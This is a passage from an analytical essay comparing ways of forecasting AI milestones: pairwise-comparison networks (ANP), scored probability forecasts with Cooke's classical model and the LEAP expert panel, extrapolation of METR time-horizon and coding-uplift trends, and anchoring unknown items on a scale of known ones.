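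The feedback matters far less. The expected wait would be 18.6 months if compute were the only driver and 29.4 months if algorithms were. With any amount of feedback, the answer must lie between those two figures, because the windows' final priorities are a weighted average of the compute and algorithms columns. Weighting the drivers equally and ignoring the feedback gives 24.0 months, half a month more than the full network. Adding the link between the drivers gives 23.7.

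The median is a better summary than the mean when the last window is so uncertain. If the chance is spread evenly within each window, the cumulative priority reaches 50% after about 15 months, wherever the last window ends.

### Are the priorities probabilities?

Multiplying priorities by midpoints makes sense only if the priorities are probabilities. Rozann Saaty (2007), in *Validating the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, confirms that she and her colleagues treated them as probabilities when they forecast an upturn in the US economy. Priorities are never negative and add up to 1, but that isn't enough to make them probabilities. The weights of four cities in a decision about where to live also add up to 1, because the analyst divides them by their sum.

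When the items are time windows, the division leaves no probability that the milestone will arrive after the last window ends. If the expert sees a 20% chance that it will take more than 84 months, the three windows have probabilities of 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17, and the median wait rises from about 15 months to 24. The analyst can't calculate a mean until somebody decides how long the wait would be in that remaining 20% of cases.

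Saaty's 1 to 9 scale also keeps the priorities from becoming extreme. With three windows, an expert whose answers are consistent and stay within the scale can't give any window less than about 5%, even if she thinks it almost impossible. Averaging over the drivers then pulls the priorities closer together. As a result, an expert with a firm opinion about the date can look undecided.

The two kinds of question in the example also overlap. If the answers are probabilities, they must satisfy Bayes' rule, which connects the chance of a window given a driver with the chance of a driver given a window. The expert made the first window twice as likely given compute (0.60) as given algorithms (0.30), so an arrival in that window should double the odds that compute was the driver. She put those odds at 7 to 3 after such an arrival, so they must have been 7 to 6 beforehand, a share of 0.54 for compute.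 The same calculation gives 0.62 for the middle window and 0.46 for the last, but all three shares should be equal.

These three numbers should be identical, because they all describe compute's share before anyone knows when the milestone will arrive. The expert's answers are therefore incoherent, meaning they break the laws of probability. ANP returns a compromise of 0.549 without any warning. The consistency ratio doesn't detect the problem, because the analyst calculates it separately for each set of comparisons, and every set in the example could be perfectly consistent.

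An analyst could run this check herself, show the expert the three figures and ask which answers to change. But if the expert made the figures agree, her answers about any single window would be enough to determine compute's share. The loop would then be a useful check on her answers, but it would no longer add anything to the forecast.

A defender of ANP could reasonably read the question as asking for compute's share of influence, not the probability that compute was the cause. Bayes' rule would then not apply to the 0.7, but the final priorities would mix likelihoods with shares of influence, and it would be hard to justify multiplying them by a number of months.

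### Forecasting American recoveries

Users of ANP have often tested it on market shares, which they can look up. Forecasts of when the US economy would recover from a recession are much closer to forecasts of AI milestones, because the answer was a date that nobody knew yet. *Economic Forecasting with Tangible and Intangible Criteria* (Saaty, 2010) lists three such forecasts, for 1992, 2001 and 2008–2009. They can be compared with the official dates of US recessions, which are set by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation.

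The 1992 forecast adds little to the record. *The Business-Cycle Peak of March 2001* (Hall, Feldstein and colleagues, 2001), the NBER committee's report on the 2001 recession, dates the start of the preceding expansion to March 1991. By that measure the recovery was well under way before 1992 began, although few people knew it. A New York Times headline from December 1992, cited in *Forecasting the resurgence of the US economy in 2001*, announced that the recession had ended 21 months earlier. The forecasters may have meant a different sort of recovery, such as stronger growth, but then the official date can't confirm their forecast.

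Blair, Nachtmann and colleagues (2002) published the second forecast, dated 7 April 2001. They began with three broad forces: aggregate demand, aggregate supply and the geopolitical context. They placed more specific factors, such as consumer spending, monetary policy and labour costs, under these forces, and four time windows for the recovery at the bottom. They then linked the windows back to the three forces and compared the forces separately for each window, because they expected the importance of each force to depend on how soon the recovery came. They call a hierarchy that loops back on itself a "holarchy".

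The third forecast, *Forecasting the resurgence of the U.S. economy in 2010* (Blair, Mandelker and colleagues, 2010), dates from early December 2008 and uses the same design. The forecasters considered, for example, whether consumption made a recovery more likely in the first six months or the next six, and judged the later period three times as likely. They also considered whether demand or supply would have more influence if the recovery came within six months, and favored demand by 7 to 1. Among the seven factors under aggregate demand, consumption received a priority of 0.355, monetary policy 0.227 and fiscal policy 0.208.

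The table compares the two forecasts with the official dates. The equal-priorities row shows the wait calculated from the same windows when each gets a quarter of the weight, without expert judgment about which is more likely.

| | April 2001 | December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, in months ahead | 0–3, 3–6, 6–12, 12–24 | 0–6, 6–12, 12–24, 24–36 |
| Their priorities | 0.306, 0.206, 0.182, 0.307 | 0.097, 0.200, 0.300, 0.404 |
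| Forecast wait | 8.5 months | 19.6 months |
| Wait with equal priorities | 8.3 months | 15 months |
| Official low point | November 2001 | June 2009 |
| Actual wait | about 7 months | about 6 months |

The forecasters count the 2001 forecast as a success. In a later version of *Forecasting the Resurgence of the U.S. Economy in 2001*, Blair, Nachtmann and colleagues (2006) cite a Wall Street Journal report that the recession began in March 2001 and ended eight months later. In the 2010 paper they go further and write that the NBER confirmed their result for the month in which the recovery began. This is a little generous, because the newspaper's eight months run from March, while the forecast's 8.5 months run from 7 April and end just before Christmas. The official low point was in November, so the forecast was about a month late, which is still close for a date calculated from four coarse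 windows.

The priorities behind that date were less accurate. November 2001 fell in the window from 6 to 12 months, to which the forecasters had given the lowest of the four priorities, 0.182. Equal priorities would have given that window 0.25 and produced a wait of 8.3 months, slightly closer to the truth than the forecast. The forecast may therefore have succeeded more because of the choice of windows than because of the judgments, since any fairly even priorities over those four windows give a date near the end of 2001.

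The December 2008 forecast put the recovery 19.6 months away, which the forecasters converted into late July or early August 2010. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010), the economy reached its low point in June 2009, so the forecast was 13 or 14 months too late and the predicted wait was about three times the actual one. The forecast would still be too late if recovery were defined by any of the ten monthly indicators the committee looked at, since the last to reach their low points, the two measures of employment, did so in December 2009.

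The windows again had a lot to do with the result. The recession was already a year old in December 2008, and no recession since the Second World War had lasted more than 16 months. If the low point had come in the last window, 24 to 36 months ahead, the recession would have lasted at least three years. The forecasters knew about the 16-month record but still gave that window the highest priority, 0.404. Someone who had simply assumed that this recession would match the record would have named April 2009 and missed by two months. That is easy to say in hindsight, and the financial crisis gave people good reason to expect something worse than usual. (At 18 months, the recession did turn out to be the longest since the war.)

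The forecast looks better if the priorities are read as probabilities. The forecasters gave the first 12 months a combined priority of about 0.30, and events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Reducing the four priorities to one average date hid that chance.

In the 2010 paper, the authors wrote that they would wait for the NBER to date the recovery. That September, the NBER dated its start to June 2009. But in a new version of *Forecasting the Resurgence of the U.S. Economy in 2010*, Blair, Mandelker and colleagues (2015) still conclude that the recovery would begin in the third quarter of 2010. They write that their paper "has once again demonstrated" the value of AHP as an additional tool for economic forecasting. The abstract does not mention the June 2009 date, although the NBER had announced it more than four years earlier. The abstract should have reported the miss, because an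 error of this size is useful evidence about a forecasting method.

Rozann Saaty's collection of validations has a related weakness. She says she already knew that all her examples were successes, and that a prediction may fail because of how the user set up the model. Any model can fail for that reason, but a collection of known successes can't show how often ANP forecasts succeed. The 2001 and 2008 forecasts can't show it either, because they are only two cases, one close and one far off.

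### Is the network worth the extra work?

A realistic network needs many judgments. With six drivers and five windows, the expert makes 10 comparisons of windows for each driver and 15 comparisons of drivers for each window, a total of 135 for a single milestone. Letting each driver depend on the other five adds another 60. Published counts can understate the work. The "29 pairwise comparisons" in the abstract of the 2015 paper are 29 tables of comparisons, and the table for the seven demand factors alone needs 21 judgments.

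An analyst can reduce the burden by dividing the questions among several experts or by leaving out weak links. Dividing the questions makes some sense for AI, where a chip specialist and an algorithms researcher know different things. But leaving out a link means judging its influence to be zero, and no consistency ratio tests that judgment.

Many of the questions are also hard to understand. An expert who is asked which driver would contribute more if an AI system reached a milestone within a year has to imagine the success and reason backwards to its causes. If the system needed both more compute and better algorithms, there may be no sensible way to divide the credit, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a field's length or its width contributes more to its area. Comparisons between clusters are even harder to understand, because it is unclear what an expert would mean by calling the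 time windows three times as important as the link between two drivers.

Proponents can fairly reply that experts make such attributions routinely, and that using a network at least puts them in writing, where others can dispute them. The answers also have little effect in the worked example. If the expert raises compute's share by 0.2 in all three windows, the expected wait falls only from 23.5 months to 21.1. But this is an awkward defence, because those answers are the feedback, which is the reason for using a network. The answers, and the ambiguity of the questions, would matter more if compute and algorithms pointed to very different windows.

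For AI, the most serious limitation is that the supermatrix doesn't represent time. Its tenth power describes influence that has passed through ten links, not the state of the world after ten months or ten years. Because every column adds up to 1, a loop can only redistribute a fixed amount of influence, so it can't represent growth.

Suppose every dollar invested in AI leads to 50 cents of further investment in one world and two dollars in another. The loop between investment and capability soon dies out in the first world, but in the second it accelerates until something else stops it. If companies divide the money between compute and algorithms in the same proportions in both worlds, an expert could give the same shares of influence in both. We therefore can't tell from those shares whether progress is speeding up, which is what people who worry about this feedback most want to know.

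The expert can still take acceleration into account by giving the early windows higher priorities. Saaty also proposed a version of the method in which judgments are functions of time instead of fixed numbers, so an expert could describe how the importance of compute will change. In both cases the acceleration comes from the expert's forecast. To calculate it from the feedback itself, an analyst would need a growth model with explicit estimates of how much investment each gain in capability attracts, how much capability that investment buys, and how long each step takes.

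## The case for asking for probabilities and scoring the answers

Suppose an expert gives computing power a weight of 0.56 among the causes of a coding milestone, and gives the milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. In January 2029 anyone can check whether the milestone arrived, but no measurement or event can show that the weight was wrong. The weight can only be checked for consistency with the expert's other answers. People who favour scored forecasts see this difference as the main reason to ask for probabilities.

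A single forecast provides little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because an event given a 70% chance may still not happen. With many forecasts, analysts can check whose probabilities match how often the events occur. Sarma and colleagues report that the pooled forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, have been well calibrated on the questions resolved so far.

Scoring also gives experts a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says so, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, or hedges and says 50%, it rises to 0.25. Her expected score is lowest, and so best, when she states what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and an analyst can pay experts according to it. Importance weights have no obvious equivalent. If an analyst paid for low consistency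 ratios, experts could earn the money by entering 1 in every cell.

The argument is weaker against ratio judgments about the milestones themselves. If an expert says that milestone B is twice as far away as milestone A, we can check her answer once both have been reached. The argument applies fully to weights on drivers, and so to most of the inputs to an analytic network.

### Cooke's classical model

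Scores can also help an analyst decide how much to rely on each expert. The best-known procedure, now common in risk analysis, is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991. The analyst prepares seed questions whose answers she knows or will soon learn, but which the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 5% chance that it is above the third.

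In an invented example, ten seed questions ask how many months passed between the release of a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) and the first time an AI system scored 90% on it. The expert's three numbers divide the possible answers to each question into four bands. The table shows how many of the ten true values should fall in each band and how many did.

| Band | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
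| Below her 5% quantile | 0.5 | 4 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 2 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 2 |
| Above her 95% quantile | 0.5 | 2 |

Six of the ten values surprised her, when she should have expected one. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, the analyst first measures how far the observed proportions s are from the expected proportions p:

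I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here that is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.785. She multiplies this by twice the number of questions to get 15.7, and looks that up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The probability of 15.7 or more is about 0.0013, though the chi-squared distribution is a rough approximation with so few questions. An expert with one true value in each outer band and four in each middle band would score about 0.83.

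If the analyst had asked only five questions and found the same proportions, with two values in the lowest band and one in each of the others, the 15.7 would fall to 7.8 and the score would rise to about 0.05. The expert would be just as overconfident, but there would be less evidence of it. Scores are therefore comparable only between experts who answered the same number of questions.

An expert could give ranges so wide that none of the ten values falls outside them, and still get a calibration score of 0.55 if five fall on each side of her medians. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which is higher the more narrowly an expert concentrates her probability, compared with an even spread over a broad range. The expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' distributions.

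In practice, the weights depend mostly on calibration. Suppose the overconfident expert has twice the information score of a colleague whose calibration score is 0.83. Her calibration is so poor that he still gets 99.7% of the weight. With five questions, a colleague who had three values in one middle band and two in the other would have a calibration score of 0.74, and the overconfident expert would get about 12% of the weight.

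### Do the weights work?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison of teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers had significantly better calibration and information scores on technical questions, which is some early evidence that the scores reflect expertise.

It is harder to show that Cooke's weights improve on a simple average. Cooke and Louis Goossens compared them with equal weights and with the best expert alone. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects, they scored all three methods with the same formula (calibration times information) and the same seed questions used to set Cooke's weights, which gave those weights an advantage. Abigail Colson and Cooke later split the seed questions, set the weights on one part and tested them on the other. The weights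 still beat a simple average in most of the studies they examined, though by less than before.

According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), critics also object that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule. The score depends on how many values fall in each band across all the questions, so an expert can improve it by giving an answer she doesn't believe. For example, the expert with the wide ranges, who scored 0.55, could raise her score to 0.68 by deliberately giving an absurdly high range for one question, so that a value from her upper middle band falls in the lowest band instead. Experts who are trying to help are unlikely to do this, but attaching large prizes to the score would be unwise.

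A more serious problem for AI is that the questions may not be independent. If all ten concern benchmarks from the same year, one unexpectedly good model could beat all of them early. An expert who failed to foresee that model would be wrong ten times for one reason. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* warns that even a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score because of a single shared anomaly. Software for the classical model lets the analyst reduce the effective number of questions, but the analyst then has to justify the number chosen. If the ten questions in the example count as only five, the overconfident expert's score is 0.05 instead of 0.0013.

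Weighting AI experts in this way therefore requires quite a few seed questions on fairly unrelated subjects, such as robotics, mathematics, chip production and sales. Robert Clemen, one of Cooke's critics, suggested in 2008 that the method probably needs more than ten, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes. Experts may already know the answers to questions about past benchmarks, so questions that will resolve within a few months are safer.

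No published forecast of AI milestones appears to use Cooke's weights. The closest is a large panel that collects the kind of answers Cooke's method needs but has so far weighted them differently.

### A panel that forecasts AI every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its members receive five or six questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) covers the first three waves, which included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, and about 1,400 members of the public.

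Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. At the experts' pace, ten extra seed questions would take more than an hour.

Keeping a panel together is difficult even when its members are paid. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% in the third. About 18% of the experts on the institute's invitation list worked at leading AI laboratories, but only 8% of the first wave's respondents did. Murphy and colleagues correct for this difference by giving underrepresented groups more weight, and find that it makes little difference to the results. Their weights are meant to make the panel resemble the population they set out to survey, whereas Cooke's would give more weight to the members who forecast best.

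For yes-or-no events, the panel members give a probability, which the institute scores with the Brier score. For quantities, they usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. In one question, for example, they forecast the highest score any AI model will have achieved by a given date on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The penalty for a quantile depends on the direction of the error. Suppose an expert's 25% quantile is a score of 40. She expects that the true value will probably be higher, so if it turns out to be 60, her penalty is 0.25 × 20 = 5. If it turns out to be 20, her penalty is 0.75 × 20 = 15. Experts again do best on average by stating their real beliefs.

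Quartiles are easier to think about than 5% and 95% quantiles, but they give little information about extremes. An expert whose lower and upper quartiles are 2030 and 2045 might consider 2027 quite possible or almost impossible. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and caution that it is less reliable at the ends. The early end matters most for milestones that would be dangerous if they came early.

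Much of the work goes into deciding how a question will resolve. For FrontierMath, the institute uses the scores published by Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed the benchmark. If Epoch changes the problems, the institute will commission a test on the original set. If a model has seen the problems in training, the institute may adjust or disqualify its score. Even so, questions can fail. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in school lessons because respondents understood it in opposite ways.

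The short-range questions could serve as seed questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the panel forecasts scores on the hardest part of a programming benchmark. Murphy and colleagues also suggest relying on the members with the best short-range records for long-range questions, which follows Cooke's idea but doesn't use his formula.

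### When a share of the panel is not a probability

Benchmarks are fairly easy to score, but most people who ask about AI timelines want to know something broader. A forecaster can narrow the question until it has an exact test, but this may change the answer. Sarma and colleagues suspect that prediction markets give earlier dates than surveys partly because their narrower targets are easier to reach. The institute sometimes keeps the question broad instead and lets the panel itself decide the outcome later.

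One such question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. Respondents had to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The first version of the report, released on 10 November 2025, presented these figures as the average expert's probabilities for the two scenarios.

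Within days, readers objected online that a share of the panel isn't a probability. In a simplified example, suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. She could therefore answer 20%, 26% or 10%, depending on how she reads the question.

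The institute scores this type of answer by squared error, so she would expect her best score from answering 26%. If every expert reasoned this way and expected the panel to behave as in the example, an average answer of 23% would mean a 16% chance of rapid progress. Under other assumptions about the panel, 23% would mean a different chance, so we can't recover the experts' probabilities from the published figure.

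The institute accepted the objection. By early December it had corrected the report and its announcement, which now describe the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The description is now accurate, but the correction doesn't show which question people thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question.

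The institute had a sensible reason to ask about the panel's votes. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, so a plain probability of "rapid progress" might never be scored, whereas a forecast of the votes will be. One of the institute's researchers also argued that the design separates a stubborn member's own opinion from what she expects her colleagues to conclude. Still, the critics' suggestion to ask for the plain probability as well, even if nobody can score it, seems better. The institute could then use the answers about votes to test forecasting skill and the plain answers to report what experts believe. The error affected only one of 18 questions, and the report's other main findings don't depend on it.

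A later question avoids the confusion by asking about an event that will either happen or not, so the answer is a real probability. In the eighth wave, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

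The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would ever agree and, assuming it does, gave 2050 as the median year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. For someone who held all of these median views, the overall chance by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s.

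The question still asks about opinions, so a member who thinks her colleagues will be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than when she expects it to exist. The panel will also change. Only 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves, which were less than a year apart, and most of the people who vote in the 2040s will be new.

### What defenders of pairwise comparison can reply

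Defenders of pairwise comparison can say that a scoring rule rewards people for stating their probabilities but doesn't ensure that they have any. Someone who forecasts elections has seen many of them and has a feel for the difference between 60% and 80%. Nobody has seen a machine take over all of a surgeon's work, so a figure of 30% for that event may mean little more than "not very likely".

They can point to a 2023 survey by the institute itself on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, when people answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison. The second version changed both the format and the context, so we can't say how much the comparisons contributed or which answer was closer to the truth. But it is hard to argue that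 these people had a definite probability in mind before they were asked.

They also reply that Cooke's method works best when the seed questions resemble the questions of real interest. An engineer uses much the same knowledge to estimate how often known valves fail and how often a new valve will fail. No such seed questions exist for a milestone twenty years away. The available ones are about next year's benchmarks, and an expert may do well on them because she knows which models companies are about to release, which won't help her with 2045. Sarma and colleagues accept that experts have no track record on AGI in particular.

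This second reply is correct, but it doesn't favour pairwise comparison, because ratio judgments about distant milestones have no track record either. A consistency ratio can't substitute for one. Seed questions at least identify experts who are badly overconfident about the near future, which is a reason to doubt their ranges for 2045.

An analyst can also combine the two approaches. If experts find comparisons easier for distant milestones, she can ask them to compare those milestones in pairs and still use seed questions to test the experts. When she pools their judgments, a score on twenty resolved questions would be a better basis for weighting the experts than seniority or reputation.

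## The case for tying judgments to measured trends

An expert who names a date for a coding milestone has to judge four things at once: how capable today's AI systems are, how fast they are improving, how capable a system must be to reach the milestone, and whether the rate of improvement will change. Researchers can measure the first two. People who favour measured trends would base the forecast on those measurements and ask experts only about the capability required and the future rate of improvement.

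The trend they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced this metric. For the study, METR paid people to attempt software tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then gave the same tasks to twelve language models from 2019 to 2025 and found the task length at which each model's fitted success rate crossed 50%. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it doubled about every seven months over the whole period.

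The wording of a survey question can't change METR's trend. In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence shifted by 13 years between consecutive rounds, whereas a new AI model adds one point to METR's chart. Using a shared trend makes disagreements easier to locate, because when two people extrapolate it to different dates, others can see whether they assume different rates or different thresholds. Experts also get questions closer to their own work.

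Trends can also be wrong, but their errors show up quickly. Extrapolating the seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, would have predicted a horizon of about 2.7 hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that tabulates METR's data. The old trend would not have reached 12 hours until May 2027. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide (5.3 to 60.6 hours), but even its lower end is well above 2.7. Anyone could see this large error within a year and recalculate the rate, which nobody can do with an expert's forecast for 2047.

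### The threshold is still a judgment

A trend gives a date only after someone decides which score counts as the milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to do this for coding. Its milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used the time horizon to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would require.

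Nobody has measured that threshold, and the forecasters' views of it have changed a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mainly because of new data.

We can estimate how much each change matters by assuming steady exponential growth. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If a year means 2,000 working hours, the old threshold was 12.3 doublings away, or 68 months at the old rate. The new one is 10.7 doublings away, or 43 months at the new rate. The lower threshold accounts for 6 to 9 months of this 25-month reduction, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo's median moved by less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, probably because the AI Futures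 Model allows each doubling to come faster than the last.

That allowance makes a large difference. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 10.7 doublings then take 27 months instead of 43. If each later doubling takes 10% more time than the one before, they take 71 months. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), warns that changing the parameter for this effect could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

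By August the forecasters had come to see the threshold itself as a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In the accelerating example above, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so a forecaster could put the milestone at that point without choosing a number of hours.

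### Uplift and revenue as alternatives

The August update added two other ways to locate the milestone. The one its authors prefer is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

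The threshold matters less here than for the time horizon. In the full AI Futures Model, the required uplift is 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. The present uplift is the bigger problem. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, and an internal Anthropic survey whose answers had a geometric mean of 4. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The table shows how many months the same calculation gives for different starting points.

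| Present uplift | Months to an uplift of 20 | Months to an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 |

Using uplift therefore moves much of the uncertainty from the end of the trend to its beginning. That is an improvement because researchers can run larger trials to measure present uplift, but nobody can measure a threshold that no system has reached.

For now, though, much of the evidence is itself expert judgment. An engineer who says that AI makes her four times as fast is making a ratio judgment in which she has to imagine one of the two speeds. Anthropic's surveys went from an uplift of 1.25 to one of 4 in seven months, which would mean that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project thinks that employees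 probably overestimate their uplift, but points out that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias were also growing. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months partly because two researchers he respects had a "subjective sense" that it was longer than the surveys implied.

The other new anchor is the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In August 2026 they put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. If the milestone required ten times the present revenue, the developer would reach it in a year on the past trend. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, in which case reaching the milestone would take 14 to 17 months.

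The required revenue is again a guess, and revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability. One reader objected on the AI Futures Project blog that much of the industry's revenue in 2026 came from pilot projects and computing commitments financed by suppliers, so revenue could keep rising without better AI. Another noted that competition could hold revenue down while capability kept growing.

The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three independent measurements would, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and had already published forecasts. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Eli Lifland looked at the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

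Their final forecasts also leave a lot to judgment. All three forecasters used the same model and assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo sees a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland doesn't reach 90% until October 2070.

Anyone who combines several models must also decide how much to trust each one. Epoch AI asked its staff to weight five models of when transformative AI would arrive. The models gave probabilities from 8% to 47% that it would arrive by 2050. One staff member's weights imply a 26% chance by that year, and another's imply 41%. Pairwise comparison could produce such weights, since people can say which of two models they trust more and by how much. But no later event could confirm these weights, just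 as none could confirm weights on drivers.

### Reading unknown items off a scale with known ones

Paired judgments are more useful for placing the milestone itself. One method comes from the nuclear industry. In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed to know how often plant operators make particular mistakes, and few records existed. *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) describes how to obtain these error rates from experts, and *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984) reports tests of two of the procedures.

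In the paired version, each expert says which of two tasks is likelier to go wrong. The analyst converts the experts' votes into positions on Thurstone's scale, which has no natural zero and no natural unit. Two anchor items with known error probabilities supply both. The analyst assumes that

log p = a s + b

where p is the probability of an error, s is the task's position on the scale, and the anchors determine a and b. In the worked example by Comer and colleagues, the safest of six tasks is at −0.64 and has a known error probability of 0.0004. The riskiest is at 0.84 and has a probability of 0.01. This makes a about 0.94 and b about −2.80, so a task at 0.38 has an error probability of about 0.004.

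For AI milestones, the known quantity is a date. If capability grows exponentially, equal ratios of difficulty take equal amounts of time, so the date rises linearly with the logarithm of difficulty. Suppose an expert judges the difficulties of three milestones to be 1 : 2 : 7, and AI systems reached the first two 9 months apart. One doubling of difficulty then takes 9 months, and a factor of 7 is 2.81 doublings, so the third milestone should arrive about 25 months after the first. If the expert had judged the second milestone to be only 1.5 times as difficult as the first, the estimate would be about 43 months.

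Seaver and Stillwell point out that ratio judgments need only one anchor, because a ratio scale already has a zero. To forecast dates, the analyst still needs a second anchor, or a measured trend, to know how long a doubling takes. The second anchor also corrects one kind of error. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri found that most people understate ratios, and understate large ones more. If the expert's answers are the true ratios raised to the power of 0.8, she will say 1 : 1.74 : 4.74 instead of 1 : 2 : 7. The forecast is still 25 months, because the exponent multiplies both logarithms and cancels out. For the same reason, the forecast stays the same if an expert's answers on Saaty's scale really stand for their squares or their square roots.

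This correction is valuable because people may be poor at judging ratios. Seaver and Stillwell cite a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and others in which people could generally tell which of two events was likelier if one was at least twice as likely as the other, but were not very good at saying how many times likelier it was.

A one-off mistake about an anchor doesn't cancel out, as the 43-month answer shows, but the analyst can limit its effect by choosing anchors that are far apart in difficulty. Suppose the second anchor is 6 times as difficult as the first, instead of twice as difficult, and AI systems reached it 23 months after the first. If the expert again understates the ratio by a quarter, as she did when she said 1.5 instead of 2, the answer for the third milestone is 30 months.

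Comer and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice, and they call the conversion to probabilities the most critical step in the paired method. One of their anchors had an estimated error probability of two in a million, which lowered the estimates for the other tasks. When they took the anchors from a published handbook instead, one had a probability of 0.25 and raised the estimates. For several tasks, using four anchors instead of two changed the estimate almost tenfold. They recommend using four where possible, spread evenly along the scale.

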